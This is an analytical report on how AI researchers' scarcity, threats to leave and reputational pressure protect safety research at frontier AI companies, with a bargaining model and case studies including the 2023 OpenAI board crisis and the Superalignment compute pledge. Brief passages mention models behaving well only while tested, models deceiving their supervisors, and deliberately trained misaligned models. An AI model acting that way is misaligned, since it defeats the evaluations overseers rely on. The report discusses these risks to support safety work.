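# Researchers' bargaining power and reputation as informal protection for AI safety research

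## What safety research needs inside an AI company, and what can protect it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers didn't intend. Much of it takes place inside frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, because they own the models and chips the work requires. These companies also sell products, so their safety researchers share a budget, computing power (compute) and a schedule with colleagues who are trying to ship the next model. Some of the safety work will bring in no money for years, if ever.

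Much of the protection for safety research is informal. Good researchers are scarce, they can leave or object in public, and companies care about their reputation among the people they hope to hire. This pressure can change what a company does or supports and, separately, it can win chips, staff and time for safety research. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, a report for the news site Axios, Curi (2026) writes that OpenAI employees say they helped move their company from resisting AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Curi mentions no chips or staff for safety work that came with this policy change.

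Most of the evidence comes from four companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders, led by Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, making it the first frontier AI company to go public, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That description excludes Alphabet and Meta, whose shares have traded for years and whose AI laboratories are part of much larger businesses.

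### Long-horizon safety research

Long-horizon safety research is work on making advanced AI controllable and trustworthy that nobody expects to help a product or release soon. One example is interpretability. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no engineer decided what any one of them is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the patterns inside the model stand for and which of them lead to a given answer. They do this partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that its models' possible awareness of evaluations significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

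Another example is the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than people. Companies now train models in part by having people judge their answers, which works while the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. A person can check a ten-line program by eye, but not one with a hundred thousand lines. Researchers have proposed splitting such work into pieces that a person can check, or having one AI system look for faults in another's output. Nobody has shown that these methods hold up against a system that is trying to deceive its supervisors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, a researcher at a frontier company told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current methods would then fail.

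Plenty of safety work falls outside the definition because it serves a product already on sale. Companies run classifiers, small models that detect misuse, alongside their chatbots. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. People familiar with her exit called that mission "impossible", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report. Her work was safety work by any ordinary meaning, but it concerned a product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

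Long-term research need not concern safety. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI vice-president of research, wanted to build models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know, which is a long-term project to make models more capable. When OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term work, he told the same reporters that "long-term, foundational research" still took most of its compute, and described a roadmap towards "an automated researcher". He may well be right about the compute, but his statement doesn't show how much of it, if any, went to making such a system controllable.

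Safety and capabilities work are hard to separate, even with care. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute. They count as "capabilities" all compute used for work that makes models even slightly more capable, including work that also makes them safer, but concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. A company with a looser rule for what counts as safety could report a larger safety share without changing how it uses its chips.

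### What the work consumes

Safety research needs compute first because so much else depends on it. An interpretability team has to run the model it studies, often many thousands of times, and a team that tests methods of supervision has to train models with them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes how a frontier company divides its chips among serving customers, developing stronger models and making those models safer, so a chip used for safety research is unavailable for the other two. The paper's reference case gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. These figures are modeling assumptions, not measurements of any company.

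In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity, 58 percent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A team that asks for chips is therefore asking for a share of the company's largest expense. In its draft prospectus, Hindustan Times reported, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear and said that it had to divide limited funds between compute, expensive talent and safety.

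Teams get their chips in different ways. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company told the Financial Times that executives had often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little to validate their ideas. One former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". These complaints came from people working on video, images and other non-language projects, so they are not direct evidence about safety teams. But they do show what can happen to proposals with only a remote benefit to the main product when the executives judging them are also responsible for that product.

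Long-horizon safety research also needs senior staff who can pick a question that may occupy them for years and who know when to give it up. Those people could usually improve the next model instead, and they are expensive. Curi reports that competition between companies drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An executive who leaves such a person on a safety project gives up what that person would have added to the product, and faces the same choice at each reorganisation.

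Time free from release work is harder to see in a budget. Safety teams often test new models before launch, so a launch can use up the weeks they had set aside for research. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which the company released that May. A schedule that short weakens the tests and leaves no time for other work. Competition adds to the pressure. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. An interpretability project can nearly always wait another month without visible harm, so it tends to be postponed.

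Researchers also need permission to publish. Outsiders can check a result only if they can read it, and a researcher whose work stays secret has little to show the next employer. Product and legal teams may want to hold a paper back because it could give a rival a useful technique, or because a careful study of how a model deceives people could bring bad press for a product. The trade publication Capacity reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, complained in an internal email that the company hesitated to publish studies that might cast AI in a negative light. His subject was economics and the account is second-hand, but a safety team with an awkward finding would face the same objection. Publishing uses hardly any chips and probably takes fewer resources than anything else safety researchers need, but one cautious manager can block it.

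### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for what unhappy members of an organisation can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to change the organisation from within. An employee who resigns exits, as does a customer who switches brands. Complaints, petitions and arguments in meetings are forms of voice.

Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly although lorries competed with them for freight, when an economist would expect competition to force an improvement. He argued that the shippers who minded the bad service most had moved to lorries, while the state covered the railways' losses, so nobody with a strong interest in better trains was left to complain. He saw the same thing in schools, where the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children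 to private ones, and the public school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it.

Easy exit can weaken voice. When quality falls, the members who notice first and mind most have the strongest reason both to complain and to leave. If leaving is easy, they go, and those who remain complain less. Managers then feel less pressure, and quality can fall further.

The possibility of exit also lends weight to voice, because managers can ignore a complainer who has nowhere to go. Hirschman thought voice worked best where members could leave but did not find it too easy or too attractive. Loyalty, the third term of his title, helps because a member who is attached to an organisation puts off leaving and may speak up in the meantime.

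Anthropic began with a large exit from OpenAI. On Hirschman's account, OpenAI lost at once several of the people most inclined to argue inside it for caution. Unlike those who left the railway in his example, they built a competitor, which could then hire others who were unhappy at OpenAI. Vallone joined Anthropic in January 2026.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose effects reach people after they have left. An official who resigns from government still lives with its foreign policy, and Hirschman had in mind the American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Such officials can always reason that things would be worse without them, and this reasoning grows more persuasive as things get worse. Hirschman saw how easily it becomes an excuse for silence. A researcher who believes that advanced AI could endanger everyone is in much the same position, because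 resigning makes the researcher no safer. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had interviewed more than 200 experts for a report commissioned by the US State Department, found some laboratory employees weighing whether to speak out. One of the report's writers told TIME that many of those who shared worries expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public (*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

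### Informal and formal protection

Informal protection rests on people, reputation and custom, with no rule or contract that others can enforce. Examples include a head of research who keeps a team out of release work, a habit of letting researchers choose their own projects, and an executive's fear that a cut will set off resignations. Formal protection is written into a law, contract, charter, budget rule or published company policy. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured for safety research, but nobody outside the company could enforce this, so the promise was informal.

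Writing a protection down does not make it strong, since a company can rewrite its own policy. Four questions help in judging any protection, whichever kind it is:

1. What exactly does it protect? "Support for safety" could mean chips, posts, time or the right to publish. A share of compute means little until one knows the total. Anthropic put safety at about 6 percent of its AI research compute in a sample week in July 2026, and if customers took 45 percent of all its chips, as in the model above, that would come to about 3 percent of the whole.
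2. Who can withdraw it? This may be a manager, a chief executive, a board or a legislature, and the answer can be surprising. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that selects members of its board. According to the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-sale filing, the founders and the employees together can overrule it.
3. What would withdrawal cost them? The price may be a fine, a lawsuit, bad press or the loss of people whom the company needs. It has to be high enough to matter. Tworek had spent seven years at OpenAI and had led its work on models that reason, and people close to him said that its leaders still turned down his requests for compute and staff. He left in January 2026. They evidently thought that they could bear losing him.
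4. Does it survive the departure of the people who won it? A researcher with the chief executive's ear may keep chips flowing to a team for years and then take the arrangement along to the next job.

The last question matters more for long-term work than for most. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes safety research as building up knowledge that reduces every later hazard. If that is roughly right, a team that loses its chips halfway through a project also loses what the finished project would have contributed to every later model.

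### Safety researchers and capability researchers

Not everyone who presses AI companies over safety works on it. Safety researchers study how to make models controllable and trustworthy, while capability researchers make models stronger by improving training methods and data. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", was a capability researcher. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. According to Kim's opinion article *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, he left before his stock options vested and became his own.

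Concern about risk also isn't limited to people with safety titles. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a 2026 statement urging the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, as a signatory. It also lists three people who direct research much broader than safety: Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

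Capability researchers should have more bargaining power than safety researchers, however, and they may want to use it for something other than a safety budget. By definition, the next release does not depend on long-horizon safety research, so a company that loses a safety researcher may not feel the effects for a long time. If it loses someone who knows how to run a large training run, it may feel them within weeks. Tworek's stand-off with OpenAI's leaders was over his own research on learning, and Coxon complained that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself.

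## How scarce skills become a credible threat to leave

OpenAI let Jerry Tworek leave, but half a year earlier it had hurriedly reworked its pay to stop other researchers from joining Meta. A threat to leave gives a researcher bargaining power if the company would lose a lot, could not easily replace them, and believes they have a good alternative. Economists combine these conditions in a simple model of bargaining.

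### A simple bargaining model

Let v be what a researcher's work is worth to the company over a year, before her pay. Let f be the company's fallback: what it would have if she left and it hired a replacement or spread her work among colleagues, after paying for that. Let o be her outside offer, such as a rival's pay package. If she stays, the two sides have v to divide between them. If she goes, the company has f and she has o. Staying therefore creates a surplus of v − f − o. The fraction of the surplus that she can get for herself is β, which runs from 0, for someone who has to take whatever the company proposes, to 1. Her package is then

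w = o + β(v − f − o)

Suppose a researcher's work is worth v = 30 to her company, its fallback without her is worth f = 10, and her outside offer is o = 12, all in millions of dollars a year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. The surplus from her staying is v − f − o = 8. With β = 0.5, she gets half of it on top of her outside offer, so her pay is w = 16. The company keeps 14, which is 4 more than its fallback.

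Scarce skills matter mainly because they lower f. If the company could find someone nearly as good, f might be 18 instead of 10. The surplus would then be zero, and the company would pay her no more than her outside offer of 12. If f were 20, it would let her go.

Now suppose that she wants compute for safety research instead of a bigger salary, and agrees to stay for the 12 million dollars she could get elsewhere. Before any spending on that compute, the company would have 18 million if she stays and 10 million if she leaves, so it would spend up to 8 million on compute to keep her. It would take thirteen such researchers acting together to win a safety programme costing 100 million, since twelve could win at most 96 million, and more expensive programmes would take more researchers.

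Thirteen is a low estimate, because it is based on the company giving up the entire surplus. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, each researcher wins $4 million of compute and the programme needs twenty-five of them. It also needs twenty-five if researchers have already negotiated their pay up to $16 million each, because the company then has only $4 million per researcher left to concede. Pay rises and compute grants come out of the same surplus, so a company that answers a threat to leave with higher pay has less left to give in compute.

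The arithmetic depends on thirteen departures hurting thirteen times as much as one. They may hurt more, since colleagues can cover for one missing person but not for thirteen, and a smaller group might then be enough. They may also hurt less. If a training run can't continue without each of five specialists, any one of them can threaten the whole run, but losing all five would do it no more damage than losing one.

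Two other important assumptions are that the programme is worth nothing to the company and that a researcher will never stay for less than her outside offer. But the programme might bring the company some benefit, such as a better reputation among recruits, and a researcher who cares about the programme might stay for less. The company could then spend the pay she gives up on chips at no loss to itself.

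The company also has to believe that the researcher would leave. If she earns 12 million a year and has an outside offer of 12 million, she loses no pay by leaving. If she earns 16 million, she would give up 4 million a year by taking the same offer, and her manager may reasonably guess that she will stay even if the company refuses her request for compute.

### What scientists give up for research freedom

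The best-known evidence on how much pay researchers will give up for the work they want comes from the economist Scott Stern's study of biologists, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999). Stern points out that simple salary comparisons can hide this trade-off, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Pay and freedom can therefore look unrelated even if every scientist accepts less money in exchange for freedom.

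Stern solved this by comparing different offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were finishing a job search, most of them postdoctoral researchers. He kept the 66 who had received more than one research offer, for a total of 166 offers. For each offer he asked about the salary and whether the employer would let the scientist publish or continue existing projects.

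Across the whole sample, salary was almost unrelated to permission to publish. But among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less. The average salary was a little over $60,000, so a scientist who chose a job that allowed publishing gave up roughly $15,000 a year. Jobs that let people continue their earlier research also paid less, although this result weakened once Stern controlled for the type of employer.

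The 25 percent estimate depends on perhaps a dozen jobs that did not allow publishing, since more than nine in ten did. When Stern left out universities and postdoctoral posts, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. He advised caution because of the small sample.

The main later criticism is that the average hides large differences between researchers. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates from top institutions and those who rated their own ability highly wanted more pay to give up publishing, but they were also more expensive to hire where they could publish.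 So a company that offers freedom to publish may get its best researchers for less than they would otherwise cost, but they will still be expensive.

An earlier study, *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), found that doctoral students who preferred industry were less attached to academic science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Access to resources is relevant here because universities mostly can't match industry's compute. According to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, elite AI researchers cite compute, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach.

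If AI researchers behaved like Stern's average biologist, the researcher in the example would stay for 9 million instead of 12 million. The company could then give her 11 million in compute, and the programme would need ten people instead of thirteen. AI researchers would probably accept a smaller pay cut than this, because Stern's biologists gave up pay to work on their own papers and projects. A shared safety programme benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever took the pay cut, so each of them has a reason to let the others take it.

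### Who is scarce

Few people have trained a frontier model from start to finish. Aaron Sines, who recruits AI specialists, estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can build a large general model and get it into use, according to the Korean reporter 이 in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. These people know things that aren't in papers or code, such as which data they threw out, which experiments failed and what they would change next time.

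Researchers at Chinese companies call this knowledge the "recipe", according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A headhunter interviewed in the article counted about 200 people in China who could lead a large pretraining run. Some candidates had begun to describe their team's methods in job interviews with rivals.

In June 2025 Meta made a push to recruit researchers with these skills. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and brought in Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang to run a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, contacted candidates himself. Within weeks he had hired the three researchers who set up OpenAI's Zurich office, along with Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's Mark Chen told his staff it felt as though someone had broken into their home and stolen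 something. He said the company's leaders were revising pay and talking day and night with people who had offers.

The size of the offers is uncertain. Sam Altman claimed Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, with still larger annual pay. People on Meta's side called this exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich researchers, said he had received no such bonus. Meta reportedly offered more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's foundation models. He took the job, and several of his colleagues followed. His team had only 50 to 60 people, so losing a few senior members led Apple to reorganise it.

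In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on these salaries, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues that buyers base their bids much more on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher than on what the researcher produces. This effect belongs under f in the model. A researcher who joins a competitor leaves the same gap as one who retires, but also takes know-how to the competitor. This makes the company's fallback worse, so it will pay more to keep the researcher. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Meta's offers cheap compared with the value such people create.

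On this argument, researchers earn a premium because their skills are scarce. If training large models became routine, their pay would fall even if they were as good as ever. Exame reports that some researchers fear a similar loss of bargaining power as AI systems take over part of the work of building new models.

OpenAI was clearly also paying to keep people well below the top. Its stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, though a few very large grants may account for much of that average.

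Staff turnover suggests that not everyone in these laboratories has leverage. 宁明亮Seerning cites figures from People in AI, which tracks careers in the field, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. A company that can hire 778 research scientists in a year can replace most of those who leave, but it has no good substitute for the few whose work nobody else has done.

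Safety researchers are rarer still. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that in 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. An estimate for technical work in 2022 was about 300. The 2025 count covers universities, non-profits and companies. It relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, with a fair amount of guessing, and can miss people at large companies who spend only part of their time on safety.

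A count inside the companies is lower. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, focus on making AI safe, according to Mentat's short summary, *Safety's rounding error*. The summary gives about 200 for OpenAI and only two or three for xAI, and notes that the column doesn't define "safety". If the 373 include people who moderate content or test products, the number doing long-horizon safety research is smaller.

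Senior researchers are the scarcest in this group. The field was roughly half as large in 2022 as in 2025, so at most a little over half of the 2025 workforce can have spent three years in it, although some newcomers had long careers elsewhere in machine learning. Bright graduates who want to do safety research are easier to find, and fellowship programmes train more each year. Companies will struggle to find someone who has run an interpretability team for five years and knows which of its ideas didn't work. A senior researcher's threat to leave therefore carries more weight than a junior's, because several juniors may lose the only person able to direct them.

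### Whose leverage it is

By headcount, then, safety researchers are at least as scarce as the people who build models. But their bargaining power is weaker, because scarcity raises a price only when the buyer would lose something without the scarce thing. In the model, a pure long-horizon safety researcher's work is worth nothing to a company that cares only about products, so v is zero. The company loses nothing if she leaves, so f is zero too. If she has an outside offer of 12 million, perhaps for capability work, the surplus is minus 12 million, and the company would let her leave.

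Companies do employ such people, so they must value the work for some other reason. Their leaders may believe that it matters, or they may want to satisfy regulators, customers and recruits. These reasons all count towards v, but their weight is a matter of judgment. A chief executive can quickly decide that a line of safety research is less important than it looked last year, but no such decision reduces the cost of a failed training run.

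Departures from OpenAI offer a rough test of the worked example, in which thirteen people acting together can win a large programme. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, said in August 2024 that only about 16 remained of about 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work. He described this as "people sort of individually giving up" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). About fourteen people had left, but they left one at a time, and people who have already left can no longer threaten to withhold their work. Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's count, and OpenAI responded with a general statement that it was proud of its safety record.

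A safety researcher's outside offers may also depend on skills that have little to do with safety. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI before she left in late 2024 and helped to found the start-up Thinking Machines. Exame reported that she returned to OpenAI in 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A researcher like her can bargain hard, but a rival may want to hire her for capabilities work.

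Capability researchers who sympathise with safety research therefore hold most of the leverage that could protect it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies give way to criticism partly because they fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. An OpenAI investor made a similar point to Curi, saying that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to retain top researchers. Neither source is neutral, since the investor owns part of OpenAI and Wiblin was calling for more pressure on the companies, but they agree on the mechanism despite wanting rather different things.

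However, a sympathetic capability researcher who would resign over a reckless release might not resign over a cut to an interpretability team's compute budget. A release is public and happens on a particular date, so many people can object at once, whereas a budget cut is often invisible outside the affected team. Researchers are therefore better placed to change a company's public position than to secure a steady supply of chips for safety work.

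### The threat to join Microsoft

In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. On Friday the 17th the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. The same day OpenAI employees published a letter saying they might join them there unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. By Wednesday the 22nd OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return.

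In the model's terms, f had fallen sharply, because the board could have replaced one executive, and might have replaced a dozen researchers, but not nine tenths of the company. The outside offer was also unusually solid. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the signatories that there were jobs for all of them, so nobody had to look for work or persuade an investor. Acting together was easy too, since each new signature made the next one safer.

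Staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. For anyone expecting to sell, staying at OpenAI without Altman might have been worse than the upheaval of moving. Some employees later told reporters that they had never much wanted to work for Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff, but it worked because the board had no safe way to find out.

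The staff got their chief executive back, as they had asked. More business-minded members replaced most of the old board, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the three members who left had been focused on AGI safety and that their removal "sort of sealed the deal" for him. The staff's letter did not include a demand for safety compute, and the signatories did not get any. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

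The episode shows that researchers can overturn a decision by a company's top leadership, but it is poor evidence that they can protect safety research. If anything, it removed board members who might have used their formal powers to defend that research. It also depended on conditions that would be hard to reproduce in a safety campaign: almost all the employees wanted the same thing, a rival had promised to hire them all, and their demand served their own financial interests.

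### The founding of Anthropic

Three years earlier, a much smaller group had left OpenAI without publicly threatening to. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela and several researchers who had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, left around the same time, and together they founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

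No rival was offering Anthropic's founders what they wanted, so they had to create their own outside option by starting a company. They could do this because investors would back people who had trained a frontier model, and Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021. A team of the same size that had published only safety papers would have found it far harder to raise that money. The founders' bargaining power came from their capability skills, although their motive was concern about safety.

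The departure seems to have won nothing at OpenAI. Nobody has reported that the company offered the group a safety budget to stay, or that it created one because they left. The group gained control over how compute was divided only at the company they founded, where they also had to weigh safety against products themselves.

Anthropic's founding in 2021 did strengthen the position of the safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI. Before then, an unhappy researcher could move to Google DeepMind, a university or a small non-profit. Anthropic added an employer that had frontier models and wanted to hire people specifically for safety work. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, moved there in 2024, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. In the model, this raises o for a safety researcher without requiring her to change fields, and it makes her threat to leave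 much more credible. Anthropic has since become one of the world's most valuable companies, so it can also pay very well.

Some critics think that founding Anthropic worsened the problem it was meant to solve. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the founders repeatedly chose courses that sped up AI development while offering flawed safety reasons for them. The writer admits to having already worried about safety-minded people helping AI companies, and nobody can say how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. But the objection identifies a real problem, because each strong new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry, and hurry is one reason companies take staff and time away from long-horizon research.

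### What makes leaving costly

Companies can make a threat to leave less believable in several ways, most commonly by paying people in shares that they come to own only if they stay. A typical grant vests over four years with a one-year "cliff", so someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, while someone who stays the full year receives a quarter of the grant at once. Suppose the researcher in the example would forfeit 5 million dollars in unvested shares by leaving. Her outside offer of 12 million is then worth only 7 million to her, and with the other numbers unchanged her package falls from 16 million to 13.5 million. A rival can undo this effect by paying her for the forfeited shares, which helps to explain the large signing bonuses of 2025.

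Competition for staff has made vesting less of a deterrent to leaving soon after joining. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff, the wait before new employees receive their first shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it in December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), and xAI made a similar change. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, explains that new employees start to receive equity from their first day. Despite Bloomberg's headline, OpenAI did not end vesting, so an employee who leaves early keeps some equity but still gives up whatever has not yet vested.

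The amounts at risk can be very large. Exame calculated in August 2026 that $100,000 of Anthropic shares granted in 2023 had grown to about $23 million on paper, before dilution and limits on selling. Someone with most of that grant still to vest will think hard before resigning over a research budget, whatever her principles. Exame also reports that Amodei was worried about recruits who came for the pay rather than the company's mission. Some researchers have given up valuable shares to leave or speak freely, but a joint threat won't form if enough of their colleagues hesitate.

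A share grant can keep people quiet for several years, but selling the shares can then make them hard to threaten. In December 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees were due to sell up to $10 million in shares each to the Japanese investor SoftBank (Goldman 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*). A researcher with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, and her employer knows it. Anthropic's stock-market listing should have a similar effect on its staff as they become free to sell.

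Retention pay works more directly, because it increases what a researcher would lose by leaving. OpenAI, for example, raised pay above any outside offer for some of the people Meta was trying to hire. Such a raise also makes leaving harder to justify, since colleagues may be less impressed by a safety complaint from someone who has just accepted several million dollars to stay. Elite researchers can negotiate the terms as well as the amount, while junior staff mostly take the standard contract. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among elite researchers' perks.

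A non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for some time after leaving, makes outside offers less valuable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its UK staff to such clauses for up to a year while continuing to pay them. The researcher loses little salary, but much of what a rival would pay for is her knowledge of current methods, which can become outdated in a year. A safety researcher also loses access to frontier models during that time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can join a rival immediately, while an equally skilled colleague in London may have to wait a year.

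## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power, and what became of its safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI's safety researchers looked well protected. One of the company's founders was about to lead them, Anthropic wanted people with their skills, and OpenAI had publicly promised their work a fifth of the compute it had secured. By the end of May 2024 both of their leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Because the promise specified an amount and a deadline, and several insiders later described what happened to it, it is the clearest test so far of whether informal protection can secure compute for long-horizon safety research.

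### The promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and superintelligence is a hypothetical AI much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control such a system and gave itself four years to find one.

The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on vast amounts of compute. To train this automated researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help judge answers that people find too hard to check. It would then search the trained model for bad behavior and troubling internal patterns. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

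Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the project his main research focus and led the team with Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment. Leike said that most of his earlier team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that "20% of compute is not a small amount". OpenAI ended the announcement by inviting machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, so the promised compute was also a reason to take the job.

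OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

### What the wording left open

The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so safety's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. Many readers missed this, including the South China Morning Post, which described the pledge as 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". That could include chips the company had yet to buy. OpenAI also didn't explain whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered but not received.

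The schedule was just as unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever settled how to calculate the share. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

These differences are large. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI has not said how much compute the pledge covered.

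| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5 percent of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| The same four-year total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 2.1% |

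Under the most generous reading, safety research gets fifteen times as much computing power as under the least generous. OpenAI's wording rules out the most generous reading, although it is probably what many people had in mind. Under the last reading, the company could give alignment research almost nothing until the summer of 2026 and still keep its pledge. Strictly speaking, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

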